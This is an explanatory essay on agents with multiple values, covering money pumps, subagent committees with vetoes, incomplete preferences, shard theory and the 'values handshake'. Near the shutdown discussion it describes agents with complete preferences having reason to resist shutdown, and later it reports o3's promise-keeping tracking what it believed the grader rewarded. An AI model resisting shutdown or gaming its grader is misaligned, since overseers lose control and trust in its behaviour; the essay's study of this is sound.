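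Yudkowsky expects strong and general optimisation to remove such waste wherever a better alternative is easy to find, so people won't be able to predict these mistakes in a very capable agent. But the pressure depends on how often the conflicts come up, and a robot that never meets the caretaker could keep its circular preferences for years. An observer can also see circular preferences where there are none. Someone who pays to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice and juice for tea may enjoy variety, in which case her money isn't wasted.

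The money pump is a reason to combine values consistently, but not to have fewer of them. The robot can escape it by adding up the points, which gives the kitchen 12, the hall 11 and the lounge 7. If a unit of charge is worth half a point, the robot will spend charge to move from the lounge to the hall and from the hall to the kitchen, then refuse to go back to the lounge. It still cares about all three things, so if the hall's bins came to be worth 10 points instead of 5, the hall would score 16 and the robot would go there. Like the robot that ranked situations by 3C + 2B, it has one ranking and several ends. Dulberg and colleagues' four-learner agent combined its needs in much the same way.

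### A committee in which everyone has a veto

John Wentworth (2019) argued in *Why Subagents?* that a consistent agent doesn't need a single ranking. He imagines a committee that must agree unanimously to any change of pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both, but it won't swap one topping for the other. Nobody can pump money out of it, because it never accepts a trade that leaves either member worse off.

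A free drink with the mushroom pizza might not settle the committee's choice, because the pepperoni lover could still refuse. If the committee were indifferent between the two toppings, any small bonus would be enough. Philosophers say there is a *preferential gap* when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, and they call preferences with such gaps *incomplete*. Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without circles, as long as there are finitely many options. He thinks people resemble such committees, and he would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several separate optimisers negotiating. In a reply to a reader, he adds that each would usually have a veto over decisions that affect what it cares about. He thinks this is a good model of how people respond when asked to trade one sacred value against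 another.

The same reader had pointed out that the gaps in the committee's preferences come mostly from the unanimity rule, and Wentworth agreed. If the mushroom lover could scrape the pepperoni off any pizza without mushrooms, the committee would move from pepperoni to plain cheese, from cheese to mushroom, and from mushroom to both, which is a complete ranking. The members' tastes would be the same as before, so whether an agent's preferences have gaps depends on how its values combine as well as on what they are.

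The tidying robot could treat its three values as a committee in which each has a veto. It would then refuse every swap, because each one lowers its score on at least one value. Moving from the lounge to the hall, for example, would lower its quiet score by 4 points. The robot would keep all 50 units of charge, but it would stay in the lounge, which has the lowest total.

### Do capable agents have to fill the gaps?

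Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of the theorems usually cited as coherence theorems proves that an agent must maximise expected utility or else sometimes follow a strategy that is worse by its own standards. This undermines a common argument that capable agents will maximise expected utility because they will avoid such strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not deal with trades or losses. The complete class theorem does concern inferior strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences have no gaps.

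The philosopher Ruth Chang devised a money pump for agents with gaps in their preferences. Suppose you can't rank a Fabergé egg against your wedding album, even if a dollar is added to the egg. You can take the egg and the dollar now, or move on and choose between the album and the egg alone. You don't prefer the egg and the dollar to the album, so you might move on. You don't prefer the album to the egg alone, so you might then take the egg. You would end up with only the egg when you could have had the dollar too.

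Thornley answers that you can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once you have passed up the egg and the dollar, you take the album. He argues that this policy never makes you act against your preferences, provided your strict preferences are transitive, you know which offers are coming, and you can plan ahead. A formal treatment of the idea followed in August 2023, and its author says the results hold for sequences of choices of any size.

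Some critics objected to Thornley's title. One said that Yudkowsky uses "coherence theorem" loosely, to mean any result showing that an agent avoiding some kind of waste can be viewed as having some orderly property. This may be a fair complaint about the title, but the argument for complete preferences is still missing.

A better objection is that these agents' choices depend on their history. Two people with the same tastes could face the same egg and album and choose differently because one of them had turned down a dollar. A reader of Wentworth's essay raised a related puzzle about the pizza committee. If it has no pizza and someone offers it pepperoni or mushroom, it must choose somehow, and it is unclear how close the mushroom pizza has to be before the committee counts as having it. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on the committee's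 internal structure. Such dependence makes these agents harder to predict, but not irrational. The choices of an agent with context-bound values would also depend on its history.

### Contracts between values

Wentworth later decided that gaps are a disadvantage after all. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), written with David Lorell, he credits Nate Soares with convincing him. In the essay's example, Wentworth and Lorell choose a pizza together. Both like sausage best and plain cheese least, but they disagree about the toppings in between.

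| | David's utility | John's utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

Strangers offer John and David swaps at random, and either man can veto a swap. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes it, and if they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they sometimes miss the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John gives up the first veto and David gives up the second.

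An example with invented numbers shows how a contract can help. Suppose that without one, 100 evenings end with mushroom 30 times, anchovy 30 times and pepperoni 40 times, giving David an average utility of 2.0 and John 2.1. A contract that turns 10 evenings of mushroom into anchovy and 10 of anchovy into pepperoni leaves 20 evenings of mushroom, 30 of anchovy and 50 of pepperoni, and raises each man's average by 0.1. But if the contract turned 30 evenings of anchovy into pepperoni instead of 10, David's average would fall to 1.9 and he wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. When the two men sign, they draw random numbers to decide who gives up his veto, using probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same.

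Signing the contract fills the gaps in John and David's joint preferences. If both give up their vetoes, the pair ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps have an incentive to turn themselves into utility maximisers. They call the argument an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. For example, John and David must have the same beliefs about which offers are coming, and they think about the future when they sign but ignore it when they trade.

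The contract helps the members of a committee, but an agent with gaps in its preferences may not contain any members. One critic pointed out that gaps can also come from a lack of information or of time to think. According to the formal treatment, an agent following a policy like Thornley's can't predictably do better by its own standards by choosing differently, so it has no reason to make the contract. The agent's values would also have to be separate enough to bargain, and the simple reactions that Pope and Turner describe can't bargain. Wentworth and Lorell mention that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could instead fill the gaps from outside. That seems more likely for a trained agent, though it would happen only if the agent earned more reward with the gaps filled.

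Even if the contract argument is right, the contract doesn't reduce the number of ends. After signing, John and David have agreed on a ranking of the three toppings, but John still likes pepperoni best and David still likes anchovy best.

The dispute also matters for Thornley's proposal about shutting down AI systems. An agent with complete preferences will almost always prefer either a long run or a short one that ends in shutdown, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown or to cause it. Exact indifference would avoid both, but any small change in what the agent expects would end that indifference. A preferential gap is less fragile, so Thornley suggests training agents to have one between runs of different lengths. *Why Not Subagents?* warns that the plan fails if agents tend to fill their gaps.

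### The handshake

Pope and Turner's shards already work together partly, because they all bid on one planner's plans. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how they might unite completely. In its invented story, a robot gets reward for approaching diamonds, first in simple situations and then after harder tasks such as mazes and chess. The robot develops separate tendencies to acquire, be near and look at diamonds, and weaker ones concerning power, games, human approval and reward itself. Each is strongest in different circumstances.

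In the story, the robot goes to look at some nearby diamonds and so misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. It could have acquired the 100 first and still looked at the nearby ones afterwards, so changing its habits would give it more of everything it cares about. The robot makes many such changes until it has one utility function that applies in every situation. Turner calls this a *values handshake*.

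The missed diamonds are an easy case, because the robot can do both things in the right order. But if both opportunities are about to disappear, the robot needs an exchange rate between looking at diamonds and owning them. Avoiding waste doesn't determine that rate, because any fixed rate will stop the robot from working against itself.

The researcher Wei Dai asked Turner whether an agent made of shards wouldn't eventually become an expected utility maximiser. Turner agreed that many would, but considered this a fairly mild claim, because the agent would choose its utility function to suit the values it already had. An agent that cared about dogs and diamonds wouldn't adopt a function if it could foresee that maximising it would fill the universe with things that only resembled dogs. Dai replied that shards might not be clever enough to choose well, and that competition with other AIs might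 force them to merge before they were ready. They disagreed about how safe the result would be, but neither suggested that the agent would have to stop caring about dogs or diamonds.

### Which values would survive?

Soares thinks that what emerges from reflection depends heavily on how the agent settles its conflicts. His example is that most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might conclude that they should care more about people they can't see, or that they needn't care so much about the people in front of them. The stronger feeling doesn't always survive reflection. A person may enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease may be what remains.

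Turner accepts that the process is sensitive. His main reply is that a robot that chooses plans mostly by how many diamonds they will produce won't adopt a utility function that leads to fewer diamonds. This argument applies to whichever values are in control when the robot reflects, but it doesn't establish which those will be. He adds that a strong urge isn't secure unless it is also active when the agent is thinking about itself, and he says the field needs a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions. Another participant expected an interest in science or power to do better than an urge to eat ice cream, because such an interest would be closely involved in the planning that leads an agent to reflect.

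An agent can often satisfy several values that need the same resources. Turner imagines an agent with one part that wants diamonds and another that wants staples, and suggests that some comets might be better for making one than the other. Suppose a carbon-rich comet could become 100 tonnes of diamonds or 10 of staples, and an iron-rich comet 10 tonnes of diamonds or 100 of staples. Splitting each comet equally gives 55 tonnes of each product, while specialising gives 100 of each. An agent that wanted both would have no reason to give up either. But someone who is kind to strangers and likes to see members of a rival group suffer can't satisfy both wishes about the same person, so one of these directly opposed values is likely to weaken the other.

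A value might also lose influence because it is never activated. Lawrence Chan, a researcher who set out shard theory's main claims in late 2022, describes a concern for health that steers a person away from the sweet shop. The desire for sweets then never becomes active, so nothing reinforces it. Chan suggests a toy model in which each shard has a score and the agent follows it with a probability that depends on the scores. If two shards both score 0, the agent follows each half the time. If the concern for health rises to 3 while the desire for sweets stays at 0, the agent follows the concern for health about 95% of the time, and at 5 it does so more than 99% of the time.

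In this toy model, the value that plans best could come to dominate without absorbing the others. The desire for sweets hasn't changed, so it could still matter on the rare occasions when the person walks past the shop. The model also leaves out desires that no plan can avoid, such as hunger. Chan also expects agents to become more goal-directed during training, but he is unsure whether one shard would take over or several would merge. He complains that nobody has defined a shard precisely enough to find one in a network, which makes the two outcomes hard to tell apart.

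Training can make one influence stronger at the expense of others. Højmark and colleagues found that as OpenAI trained o3 with more reinforcement learning, whether o3 kept its promises came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. But this change came from reinforcement, not from o3 reflecting on its values and reorganising them. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found in larger language models isn't evidence of merging either, because they compared different models rather than following one model's values over time.

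### One planner for many desires

One essay tries to reconcile shard theory with the idea that each person has a single stable goal. It starts with how quickly people can change their behaviour. An argument can persuade someone to stop eating pork after a lifetime of enjoying it, and a person who lives under a dictatorship can convincingly act out values they don't have. The essay concludes that, because a collection of old habits couldn't change that fast, people have a planner whose goal is to satisfy their shards as well as possible. This goal stays the same even as what people want changes over their lives.

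The planner also has to translate the shards into goals. A chess player who likes winning has to translate this into checkmating the king. Someone who is afraid of spiders can treat the fear as a nuisance to get rid of, or decide that they dislike spiders. A person brought up to follow moral rules might come to value the rules themselves, or the happiness they think the rules promote. People who start with the same reactions can end up with quite different values if they translate those reactions differently.

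If the essay is right, people might seem to have only one ultimate end, satisfying their shards. A critic objected that it makes no sense to ask whether an agent that eats cupcakes "really" wants cupcakes or wants to satisfy whatever desire its planner serves. The author replied that the claim was about the brain's machinery, and so was either true or false.

The pill that removes your desire to see your friends provides a test. If your only end were to satisfy whatever desires you had, you should be glad to swap a demanding desire for an easy one. Most people would hesitate, and the essay itself says that existing shards will oppose plans to remove them, because those plans lead to less of what the shards favour. If so, the desire for friends affects the decision directly, as well as being one of the things the planner is trying to satisfy. The planner looks more like a way of combining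 many ends than an end of its own.

Planning is a greater threat to the link between values and situations. A robot that can foresee its day will notice that it wants the kitchen when it is in the kitchen and the corridor when it is in the corridor, and that it spends 20 units of charge a day going back and forth. It could save most of that charge by deciding each morning how to divide its evening between them. It would still care about both places, but its location would no longer change its plan. It could still care more about full bins in the kitchen than in the corridor, because that is a fixed preference about places and wastes no charge.

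Someone who thinks carefully about Singer's drowning child might similarly come to care as much about distant children as about those in front of them. But many people who have heard the argument still respond more strongly to the child they can see, perhaps because they haven't thought hard enough about it or because they have decided that nearness matters. As the nuclear bomb example shows, reflection can extend a value to new situations or confine it to the old ones, and it isn't clear which is more common.

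The networks in the maze and coin experiments couldn't reflect on their own values, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether several values merge into one. An agent trained to open chests using keys, levers and lamps could provide a first test if it had a memory and could choose its next maze. While it was in a maze with a lever, researchers could offer it a choice between a maze with spare keys and an otherwise identical one without them. If it liked keys only when one was in view, it would choose at random. If it reliably chose the maze with keys, and would take a longer route to reach them, it would be planning for something it valued in a different situation.
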